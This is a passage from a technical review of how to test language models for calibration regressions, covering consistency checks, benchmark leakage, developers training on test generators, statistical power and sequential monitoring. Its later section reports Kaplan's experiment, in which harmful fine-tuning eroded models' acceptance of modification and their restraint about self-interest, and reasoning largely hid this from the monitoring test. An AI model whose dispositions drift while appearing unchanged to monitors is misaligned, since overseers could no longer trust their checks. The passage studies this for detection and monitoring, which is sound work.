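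This design works only while the provider still offers the old version. Saved forecasts are a poor substitute, because a version tested a month later may have an extra month of news. Even when both versions are tested on the same day, the newer one may have more recent training data and so forecast better for reasons unrelated to calibration. Giving both versions the same background text reduces this advantage.

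### Checks that need no outcome

A tester can find some faults in forecasts before the outcome is known. An event either happens or does not, so the probabilities of the event and its opposite must add up to 100%. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) reported that when a model was asked about both, its probabilities added up to well below 100%.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ran this check on 16 models with 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. They asked separately for the probability of success and of failure, and defined

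$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

The average Skew ranged from −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and was positive for 14 of the models. When a scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it correctly and the Skew was zero.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive Skew as optimism, but under their formula it means only that the model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%. A model that gives success 20% and failure 90% gets the same +10 as one that gives success 90% and failure 20%.

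A nonzero Skew does, however, prove miscalibration. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so half of all the statements are true however the events turn out. With a Skew of +10, the model's average probability is 55%, which is five percentage points too high, so its ECE over all the statements must be at least 0.05.

The Skew is useful for a regression test because training can change it considerably. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turned them into assistants. The Skew of Qwen3-8B fell from +16.1 to +2.1, while that of Llama-3.1-8B rose from +1.9 to +21.9, although the Llama models gave readable replies only about 60% of the time before this training. The tester should also record the average size of the deviations, ignoring their sign, because +20 on one scenario and −20 on another cancel out.

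A similar check uses nested categories. A genus cannot have more species than the family it belongs to, so if a model gives a 40% chance that the duck genus *Anas* has more than 50 species, it must give at least a 40% chance that the whole duck family does. The tester has to ask in separate conversations, or the model can adjust its second answer to fit the first. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on a related rule, that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone, and found violations in 0% to 10% of cases. When the evidence in a scenario grew steadily stronger, the same models' probabilities moved the wrong way at some point in 27% to 47% of cases.

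The third check concerns changes of belief. If a forecaster expects to be more confident tomorrow, the forecaster should be more confident now. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and expects a report that will either raise this to 80% or lower it to 30%. These values are consistent if the model gives an increase a 60% chance, because $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 30 = 60$, which makes the average change zero.

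*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test. The tester asks for a probability $b$, lets the model reason or read more evidence, asks again, and fits a line to the changes over many questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. If it is positive, high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative slope suggests over-reaction.

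Random variation in the replies also lowers the slope. If a model states 70% when it usually states 60%, its next reply will probably be lower even if it has learned nothing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to simulated research decisions, warns about this kind of noise. If the model's usual probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and each reply adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with no real tendency gets a slope of −0.2, and one with a true slope of +0.25 gets zero and passes. The tester can avoid this bias by asking for the starting belief twice, using one reply for $b$ and the other to calculate the change.

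Consistency and accuracy are only loosely connected. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that models with more predictable changes of belief tended to forecast worse. Training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions improved a measure of the consistency of its answers, but training it for that kind of consistency did not improve its forecasts.

A model can pass all three checks and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 90% to one outcome of every question and 10% to the other, and the outcomes it gives 90% happen 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.30, but it passes the first check because each pair of probabilities adds up to 100%. It passes the second because it never gives a smaller category a higher probability than the larger one that contains it. It passes the third because it repeats its numbers when asked to think again, so there are no changes to predict.

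This model would eventually fail the third check if the tester waited for real news between the two requests. Once the model had been given the outcomes, its 90% forecasts would have fallen to 60% on average and its 10% forecasts would have risen to 40%, giving a slope of −0.75. But by then the tester would have had to wait for the outcomes and could use them to calculate the calibration error directly.

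## Whether the test can be memorised or trained for

A calibration test can become less reliable in three ways. Its questions can leak into training data, so that a model recalls the answers instead of working them out. Developers can compare many candidate versions on the test and release whichever scores best. They can also train a model on the test's generator. Using a new seed for every run prevents the leak, but it removes only part of the distortion from choosing among versions and does nothing about training on the generator.

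### Evidence that questions leak

Much of the evidence concerns GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new set, GSM1k, similar in style and difficulty, to find out how much models gained from having seen GSM8k. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems, as one would expect if they had memorised some of them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.6, so memorisation of this kind probably explains only part of the drop.

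Keeping the old problems and changing the numbers takes less work than writing new problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with templates in GSM-Symbolic. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment that counts logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. Changing the numbers raised the rate of logical errors by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. For two other small models, the rate fell by 2 points. A leak should not make the original problems harder, so differences of one or two points are probably noise.

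*DCR* (2025) gives a much larger estimate for a Qwen model of the same generation and size. It assigns Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 36.1% on GSM8k and lowers its accuracy from 59.5% to 38.0% by multiplying the original figure by one minus the score. This removes credit for more than a third of the right answers, even though a model may have seen a problem without relying on that to solve it. Changing the numbers in the problems lowered Qwen's accuracy far less, and that result is better evidence because it measures performance when recall cannot help.

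Researchers also look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. If it does worse on the later questions, the earlier ones may have been in that data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the result of this check depends on how the questions are written. They used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoff dates. When the researchers instead asked models to fill in words blanked out of the abstracts of such papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one collection of papers and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on another.

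The models may have read the older papers in both cases, but rewriting the questions seems to have stopped this from helping them. Finding no drop in score therefore doesn't show that the source material was absent from training. It is still reassuring about the rewritten questions, because a leak matters to the tester only if it changes the score.

All these figures concern accuracy, but a leak also distorts measured calibration. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every answer and gets 70% right, so it is overconfident by 10 points. Its next version has memorised a fifth of the test questions and gets all of those right, which raises its accuracy on the test to 76%. The update has also raised its confidence to 86% on every answer. The measured gap is still 10 points, but on questions that have not leaked, the model's overconfidence has grown to 16 points.

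Keeping questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with most of AA-Omniscience, slows their leak into training data. But anyone who tests a closed model has to send it the questions, and *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) lists the data companies collect from such queries as one known way that test questions get into training data.

### Why a larger fixed set does not help

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for generating new questions instead of enlarging an old set. Its framework tests whether a model declines to answer when the documents it must rely on are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Language models follow 176 different instructions to insert such defects into answerable questions, and other language models check the resulting tasks. There is no exact verifier, and a human expert who examined a sample of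 the accepted tasks rejected about 7% in one set and 12% in another.

The argument itself does not depend on how the tasks are made. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that has arisen between what the fixed set measures and what the tester wants to measure, and let $\epsilon$ be the error that the tester can tolerate. If $\Delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the chance that a fixed set of $n$ questions has been wrong by more than $\epsilon$ at some point is at least

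$$1-2e^{-2n(\Delta-\epsilon)^2}$$

With a difference of five percentage points and a tolerance of three, this is about 10% for 1,000 questions and 99.9% for 10,000. A larger set reduces random error, so its score is more likely to be close to the wrong value.

With new questions for every run, the chance that any of $R$ runs is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2Re^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per run. For twelve runs, a tolerance of three points and a 5% risk of any failure, about 3,430 questions per run are enough. Both formulas apply to averages of scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy or the Brier score. They do not apply directly to ECE, which is not an average over single answers.

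The proof does not describe memorisation very well. It assumes that the score on the fixed set stays constant while the target moves away, but memorisation raises that score and leaves the target where it was. The conclusion depends only on the distance between the score and the target, so it still holds, provided that any added questions have leaked to the same extent. Adding questions that no model has seen would reduce the distance.

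A more important assumption is that each new batch is a random sample of the questions that matter at the time of the run. A frozen generator satisfies this only while the tester's target stays the same. If the tester wants to track calibration on whatever users currently ask, and users move from arithmetic to contracts, new multiplication tasks are as far from the target as old ones. A regression test avoids this problem by fixing its target in advance, but this narrows the claim it can support.

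Even if the target is fixed, the generator's problems must be representative of it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. They warn that this can multiply a bias in the original sample. They give the example of an exam that students sit without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how the model copes with larger numbers. A generator that imitated those problems would produce an unlimited supply with the same flaw.

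Talwar shows that some fixed test sets can still give trustworthy results after a leak. If a model may have trained on the test questions and the evaluator sees only its answers to them, the result is trustworthy only when a small number of inputs covers most of what people ask. For example, a transit agency's chatbot will be asked the price of a monthly pass thousands of times. The chatbot's answer matters whether or not it was memorised, and leaving the question out would make the test worse.

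When inputs vary more, additional questions can sometimes expose memorisation. Talwar borrows a method from program testing in which the evaluator checks one answer against the answers to related questions. To test whether a model has memorised 483 × 7,296, the evaluator can also ask for 483 × 2,951 and 483 × 4,345, whose answers should add up to the first. If the evaluator picks the split at random, the model is unlikely to have seen both parts. A question about a Privy Council case can't be split this way.

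### Choosing among versions by their score

Developers can distort a test without training on its questions, by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. If 20 candidate versions all state 55% confidence and have a true accuracy of 50%, each is overconfident by five points. On 1,000 tasks, chance moves measured accuracy by about 1.6 points in either direction. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the luckiest will score about three points above its true accuracy and look overconfident by only two points. It keeps that score on a fixed list of tasks if it gives the same answers again, but with a new seed its measured overconfidence returns to about five points.

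Changing the seed cannot remove an advantage that is real but limited to one kind of question. Suppose the candidates' true overconfidence on multiplication varies with a standard deviation of three points and is unrelated to their overconfidence on legal questions. Picking the best of 20 candidates by multiplication score then reduces overconfidence on multiplication by about 5.6 points, and this improvement will show up on every seed, but the expected improvement on legal questions is zero.

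The luck becomes harder to correct for when each choice depends on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. An analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, then fits a model to those variables using the same data. The model appears to have found significant relationships even when none exist.

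Their remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about a private test set. The analyst works freely on a training set, then checks whether a result found there also holds on the private set. If the two results agree closely, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives a noisy value. This reveals too little for the analyst to fit the private set, even with questions that depend on earlier replies. The number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the private set, as long as the number of disagreements stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size. A developer could use practice tasks in the same way and learn from the tester only whether the private tasks give a similar calibration score.

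Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for competitions with repeated submissions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score, so the entrant learns nothing from small lucky gains. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the worst-case error grows roughly as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

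Ordinary use may cause far less overfitting than a deliberate attack. When Blum and Hardt attacked a standard leaderboard, its accuracy deteriorated quickly, but the entries from a real Kaggle competition showed little overfitting. On those entries, the Ladder produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own method.

A regression test cannot use the Ladder unchanged, because the Ladder repeats the best earlier score when a new version does worse, which would hide every loss of calibration. A tester could still use it to limit the feedback developers get while choosing a version, then measure the released version on a new seed and publish the full result. Rules that limit feedback are most useful for fixed sets of expert questions, which are expensive to replace. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder corrects for a model that is better calibrated only on the kind of question in the test,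 because both are designed to estimate performance accurately on that kind of question.

### Training on the generator

The clearest experiments on training with generated tasks come from video games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with a generator that produces new levels for each. They trained agents by trial and reward on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on unseen levels of the same game. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

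In a second experiment, the agents met the same levels in the same order in every attempt. They became competent at the first several levels, but putting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

A competition on the same games shows roughly how much the number of training levels matters. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that the winning team averaged 0.77 when its agents could train on any number of levels and 0.61 when they had only 200 per game. A score of 1 is roughly the best possible. The team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200.

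Testing on new seeds would reveal that an agent had memorised 100 levels, but not that it had trained on 10,000, because an agent with that much practice plays new levels as well as old ones. Training is meant to produce this ability, but it also means a generator can supply enough practice that new seeds no longer show whether an agent trained for the test. The figure of 10,000 applies to small networks that learn games from images, and a language model may need far fewer or far more tasks.

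Developers can train a model for the test without intending to. Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym for training, so a tester who uses its public generators should assume that some models have been trained on them. A calibration test that used the training tasks could then miss worse calibration on other tasks, since RLVR on mathematics lowered ECE on mathematics but raised it on other subjects.

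Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train on tasks from RefusalBench and score well by learning the patterns behind its 176 instructions. They consider this less serious than memorising answers, because the model still has to apply what it learned to new documents. That defence is reasonable for a test of skill but weaker for a calibration test, where a model can do well by learning something much simpler than how to judge its own answers.

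### What a model can learn instead of calibration

A model could learn a table of its average accuracy for each type and length of task. For example, the model that gets 1% of the steps in long multiplication wrong could state 96% confidence for two-digit numbers, 78% for five digits, 37% for ten and 2% for twenty. It would then have an expected calibration gap of zero at every length, on any seed, without examining any answer.

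If the four lengths are equally common, using the table instead of always stating the overall average of 53% also improves the Brier score, from 0.249 to 0.116. A reward that includes the Brier score, such as RLCR, therefore offers a large gain for learning the table. Further gains are harder to get, because the model would have to tell which of two products of the same length it is more likely to have got wrong.

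Such a table is accurate and can be useful, but it goes out of date. If an update cuts the error rate per step to 0.1%, the model gets 90% of ten-digit products right but may still state the old figure of 37%. The test would detect this, but it would miss an update that makes the model state 95% on everything except the tasks it practised on, because the table's figures for those tasks would still be accurate.

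Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this kind of table by using group averages as labels. To test whether it had learned more than the table, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicted confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.127, against 0.177 for the simple model. On questions with several right answers, GPT-3 scored 0.290 and the simple model 0.297, although GPT-3 did clearly better on a measure similar to ECE. These figures come from a separate comparison and differ from the paper's main results, so only the differences within each pair are informative.

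GPT-3 had thus learned something beyond those three cues, at least for multiplication and division. A table with more cues, such as the number of carries, might have matched it. Lin and colleagues also suspect the fine-tuned model stated only percentages that had appeared in its training examples, which suggests it was partly repeating labels.

Besides comparing tasks of the same length, a tester can detect a memorised table of confidence levels by hiding the usual cues, for instance by putting the same multiplication into a story about crates in a warehouse. If accuracy stays the same but stated confidence changes, the model was basing its confidence on how the task looked.

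Forecasting questions allow a similar shortcut even though their answers cannot leak. ForecastBench builds its database questions from fixed templates, so a model that trains on past rounds could learn how often each template's questions resolve to "yes". It would look well calibrated until those frequencies changed.

### Keeping whole families out of training

The best defence against such shortcuts is to keep entire families of generators out of training, where a family is all the generators for one kind of task, such as arithmetic or logic puzzles. Holding back only some seeds or difficulty settings is not enough, because a model can extend a table from eight-digit numbers to nine-digit ones. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was much better calibrated on the kind of arithmetic it had trained on than on the other kinds, so even a modest change of task can reveal a difference.

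The Procgen competition is a precedent for the secrecy this requires. Mohanty and colleagues created four new games and kept them secret from entrants. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran it on both public and secret games. In the first full round, one secret game counted as much as three public games combined, so tailoring the code to the public games had limited benefit. But the agents still trained on the secret games before the organisers scored them, so the competition tested methods of learning. A held-out family is a harder test because the model is finished and has had no practice on it.

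Once a developer has used a held-out family of environments to restore a model's calibration, that family can no longer test it independently. Suppose an update makes a model overconfident on secret logic puzzles, and the developer trains it on those puzzles with a calibration reward until the score recovers. The model may have become calibrated again, or it may only have learned what confidence to state on logic puzzles, and another run with the same generator cannot show which. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a similar problem with reasoning benchmarks, where a higher score may come from peculiarities of the training process and not from better reasoning. The developer therefore needs a different family to confirm the repair, and if that family also helps to choose among several attempted repairs, it too becomes a less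 independent test.

New seeds take almost no work to produce, but every new family needs its own generator and verifier, and somebody has to check both for faults. A family added late also has no earlier results to compare with. The tester can avoid this by building several families at the start and running the reference version on all of them. If the model is closed, though, those runs send the provider examples of every family meant to stay secret. A few hundred examples may be enough for a developer to write a similar generator.

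Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors like those Sileo and colleagues found in Reasoning Gym's public generators. Once a developer has trained on a family, the tester can at least publish it so that others can check the code and regrade the saved replies.

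## How small a loss of calibration can be detected, and how the test is run after release

An unchanged model's calibration score varies from run to run, so the tester has to know how large this noise usually is before attributing a difference to an update. The tester measures it with a null run, which means running the reference version twice under identical conditions and comparing the results as if they came from two versions.

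Much of the noise comes from using new tasks. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every task and is right 90% of the time. If each run uses 1,000 new tasks, the model's measured accuracy will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, and two runs will differ by more than 2.6 points about one time in twenty.

Repeating the same tasks removes that source of noise, but the model may still answer some of them differently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that repeated runs with the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, even at the setting where a model should always choose the most likely text. At the 4.9% rate, the scores from two runs of the same 1,000 tasks would usually be within 1.4 points of each other. Changing the wording adds much more variation. With random sampling switched on, the small model Qwen-3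 8B gave inconsistent answers to TruthfulQA questions in 6.6% of repeats with the same wording and 17.2% when the wording changed.

Noise of this kind affects even easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a set of 544 elementary prompts that tests whether a model can solve a task and slight variations of it every time. The exam doesn't measure the model's stated confidence. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 92.4% of the question families. When one right answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. A low failure rate can produce a gap like this, because a model that is right 99% of the time gets ten independent attempts all right only about 90% of the time.

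Noise raises ECE on average. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so random errors in different groups of answers add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, its measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3.2 points on average. With 25 answers, the average difference is 6.4 points. A tester who gave the reference version four times as many tasks as the new one could therefore see ECE double without any change in the model.

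### How many tasks a comparison needs

Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which they call 80% power. Suppose that among answers stated at one level of confidence, accuracy falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To detect this with two independent runs, the tester needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

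such answers from each version. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,800 |
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 |

Small losses of calibration take many answers to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the loss. Tasks of medium difficulty also need more answers than easy ones, since it is harder to predict whether each answer will be correct.

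These are numbers of answers at one confidence level, not numbers of tasks. If a model states 90% confidence on a fifth of its tasks, collecting 680 such answers takes 3,400 tasks. A multiplication generator can produce that many in seconds. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so it would yield only 500 such answers. ForecastBench asks 500 questions every two weeks, so at one forecast per question a tester would need about 14 weeks, plus the wait for the outcomes.

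Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number considerably. Suppose both versions state 90% on everything, and the update turns 7% of all answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by the same five points, but the tester can ignore the 91% of tasks on which the result stayed the same. If $b$ is the share of answers that got worse and $c$ the share that got better, the required number of tasks is about

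$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[(b+c)-(b-c)^2\bigr]}{(b-c)^2}$$

which comes to 275 instead of 680. The saving depends on how similar the two versions are. If their mistakes were unrelated, 13.5% of answers would get worse and 8.5% better, and the formula would give 680 again. When the versions state different confidences, the tester can compare their overconfidence on each task, which is stated confidence minus the outcome.

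Similar questions carry less information than their number suggests. A tester might put each multiplication into six different stories, and a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. With $m$ versions of each problem and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With six versions and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 3, so 600 replies give only as much information as 200 independent ones. To allow for this, the tester can estimate the noise by repeatedly drawing a random selection of problems, keeping all six versions of each, and measuring how much the score varies between selections.

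### Testing every week without constant false alarms

If an unchanged model is tested every week at a 5% false-alarm rate and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Cutting the weekly rate to about 0.1% lowers the yearly chance to 5%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 1,490 answers from each version.

The alternative is a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every answer. For example, the tester may want to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in a model's accuracy on answers it gives at 90% confidence. The tester starts with a total of 1, then multiplies it by 0.889 (0.8/0.9) after each right answer and by 2 (0.2/0.1) after each wrong one. If the total ever reaches 20, the tester raises the alarm.

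The total works like a gambler's money in a fair game. As long as the model is right 90% of the time, the average factor is

$$0.9\times\frac{0.8}{0.9}+0.1\times\frac{0.2}{0.1}=1$$

so the total neither grows nor shrinks on average, whatever has happened so far. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. Under a fair game, the gambler's average money is still 1. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20, their money alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test goes on and however often the tester looks.

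*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses the general form of this result, Ville's inequality, to test weather forecasts. In the paper's example, a forecaster plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid, because the data influenced the decision to test. The paper's method is closely related to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, but Wald's test also sets a lower limit on the total, at which the tester stops and accepts that nothing is wrong. Arnold and colleagues consider such rigid stopping rules unsuitable for monitoring. Someone testing a released model also has no reason to stop at a lower limit, because a model that passes today may change next week.

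If the model's accuracy has fallen to 80%, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

$$0.8\ln 0.889+0.2\ln 2\approx 0.044$$

per answer. It has to reach $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, which takes about 67 answers at that rate. The actual number varies widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 60. A single test of fixed size that looked only for a fall would need about 69 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The sequential test therefore saves little on average here, but it will detect the fall eventually if the tester continues.

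The choice of factors matters more for small losses of calibration. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed to raise an alarm, calculated from average growth, for three choices of the accuracy that the tester bets on.

| True accuracy | Bet on 80% | Bet on 85% | Bet on 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67 | 85 | 160 |
| 85% | 780 | 245 | 360 |
| 88% | total shrinks | total shrinks | 1,400 |

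Betting on 80% is a poor choice for a tester who also wants to detect a fall to 85%. One solution is to keep all three totals and raise the alarm when their average reaches 20. Arnold and colleagues note that averages of this kind preserve the false-alarm guarantee. One total can trigger the alarm alone by reaching 60, so detecting a fall to 85% would take at most about 335 answers at the average growth rate.

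Answers at other confidence levels can go into the same total without being grouped. For an answer stated at confidence $c$, the tester picks a lower accuracy $q$ to bet on and multiplies the total by $q/c$ if the answer is right and by $(1-q)/(1-c)$ if it is wrong. One wrong answer at a stated confidence of 100% makes the factor infinite. That is strictly correct, since a single mistake disproves a claim of certainty, but a tester who wants to compare versions could treat 100% as 99%.

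After release, a long period without problems makes later ones harder for a sequential test to detect. If the model is right 90% of the time for 1,000 answers, the total typically shrinks so much that, after a fall to 80%, it takes about 830 more answers just to return to its starting value of 1. Restarting the total at each update avoids this, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With twelve restarts a year, the tester can keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the limit from 20 to 240, but detecting a fall to 80% then takes about 123 answers instead of 67.

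The second weakness is that the tester knows the reference version's accuracy at a given confidence only from a sample. If the tester estimates 90% and the true figure is 88%, the game is no longer fair, and the chance of a false alarm rises from at most 5% to as much as 20%. Measuring the baseline to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 answers, so the reference run should be much larger than the later runs.

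Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied continuous monitoring to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland and found that calibration failed mostly in particular periods. One family of models, for example, failed badly in the euro area during the rise in inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole sample often missed such failures, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can offset forecasts that are too high in another. Such tests could likewise miss miscalibration in a language model that is overconfident after one update and underconfident after the next.

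Grob and colleagues also explain why overlapping forecasts need a different rule. A tester who asks every month about inflation a year ahead will have collected eleven more forecasts before the first outcome arrives, so the simple product no longer has its guarantee. The tester instead keeps twelve separate totals, one for each calendar month, and averages the highest value each has reached. The alarm limit for that average is about 135 instead of 20. Generated tasks don't need this rule because the verifier gives the result at once.

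### Kaplan's trial with known changes

A tester can also check the test by changing a model on purpose to see whether the test detects it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for dispositions (stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests), not for calibration. A preliminary version of Kaplan's test included a category called "calibration and disclosure", but it covered admitting limits and not inventing references, and it had so few questions that it could detect only large changes.

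Kaplan used two open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B has no separate reasoning phase. One set of 30 questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or influence its task does not require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. A separate language model sorted the replies, and the score was the share that were aligned, such as those declining the extra resources.

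In the null test, every version answered every question twice. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about three points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the model's answers, and only 2% to 16% came from the judge, the language model that sorted the replies. Adding questions therefore improved precision more than a better judge would have. This suggests that an exact verifier would help calibration environments mainly by preventing systematic errors, since it would remove only a small part of the random error.

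To create changes of known size, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose, from 0% to 100%. He compared each fine-tuned model with a version trained only on correct answers, because comparing it with the original model would have mixed the effect of the harmful answers with that of fine-tuning itself. Training on correct answers alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off.

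With 80% power, the test could detect a change as small as about 3 points on self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on. That model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its results varied little. With reasoning off, or for Llama, the smallest detectable change was roughly 6.5 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The six wordings of each question were correlated enough to triple the variance in some comparisons. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

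The test's ability to detect the harmful training depended heavily on reasoning. The table gives the change in the aligned share on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
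| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a 75% dose, Qwen looked unchanged with reasoning on, and the 90% interval ruled out a change of more than three points. But with reasoning off, the same model had fallen by 30 points. It was also 71% of the way to the fully harmful version on a power-seeking scale measured from activity inside the network.

A little reasoning hid most of this change. In a separate experiment at the same dose, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, though less of it, and this result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly altered how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also have let the developer's original safety training take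 effect again. Part of the effect was a ceiling, since nearly all replies were aligned when reasoning was on, which left little room for differences.

Nobody has shown that reasoning hides lost calibration in the same way, but the possibility justifies testing with reasoning both on and off, especially because operators often shorten reasoning to save money. Two other details of the trial apply to any regression test. The fine-tuned Qwen often used up its token limit before answering, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, which probably hid part of the change. The same model's score also varied by up to three points between servers, which a null run on a single server would miss.

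A single overall score can hide a large change in one disposition, as it did in the preliminary version. Across seven dispositions combined, the fully harmful version of Qwen did not differ significantly from the version trained on correct advice, although its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. Separate scores increase the chance of a false alarm, because ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

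A tester can create a calibration change of known size without training a model. The tester takes saved replies from the reference version, replaces every stated confidence of 85% with 90%, and measures how often the test flags the change. If the test usually misses it, the test will usually miss a real change of the same kind and size too.

### Tests that detect any change in behaviour

Some tests look for a change in a model's behaviour without deciding whether the change is bad. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each prompt to the old and new versions and score both replies between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Their sequential test also starts with a total of 1 and raises the alarm at 20. But the tester does not have to choose what change to bet on, because a small neural network learns from the earlier replies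 which scores are typical of each version. For each prompt, the total changes by the factor

$$\frac{1+\phi(s)-\phi(s')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of the old and new versions, $\phi$ is the network's output, and $\epsilon$ is the change that the tester is willing to tolerate. If $\phi$ is 0.2 for the old reply and −0.1 for the new one, and the tolerance is zero, the total grows by 30%. If the versions behave alike, the two outputs are equal on average and the total does not tend to grow.

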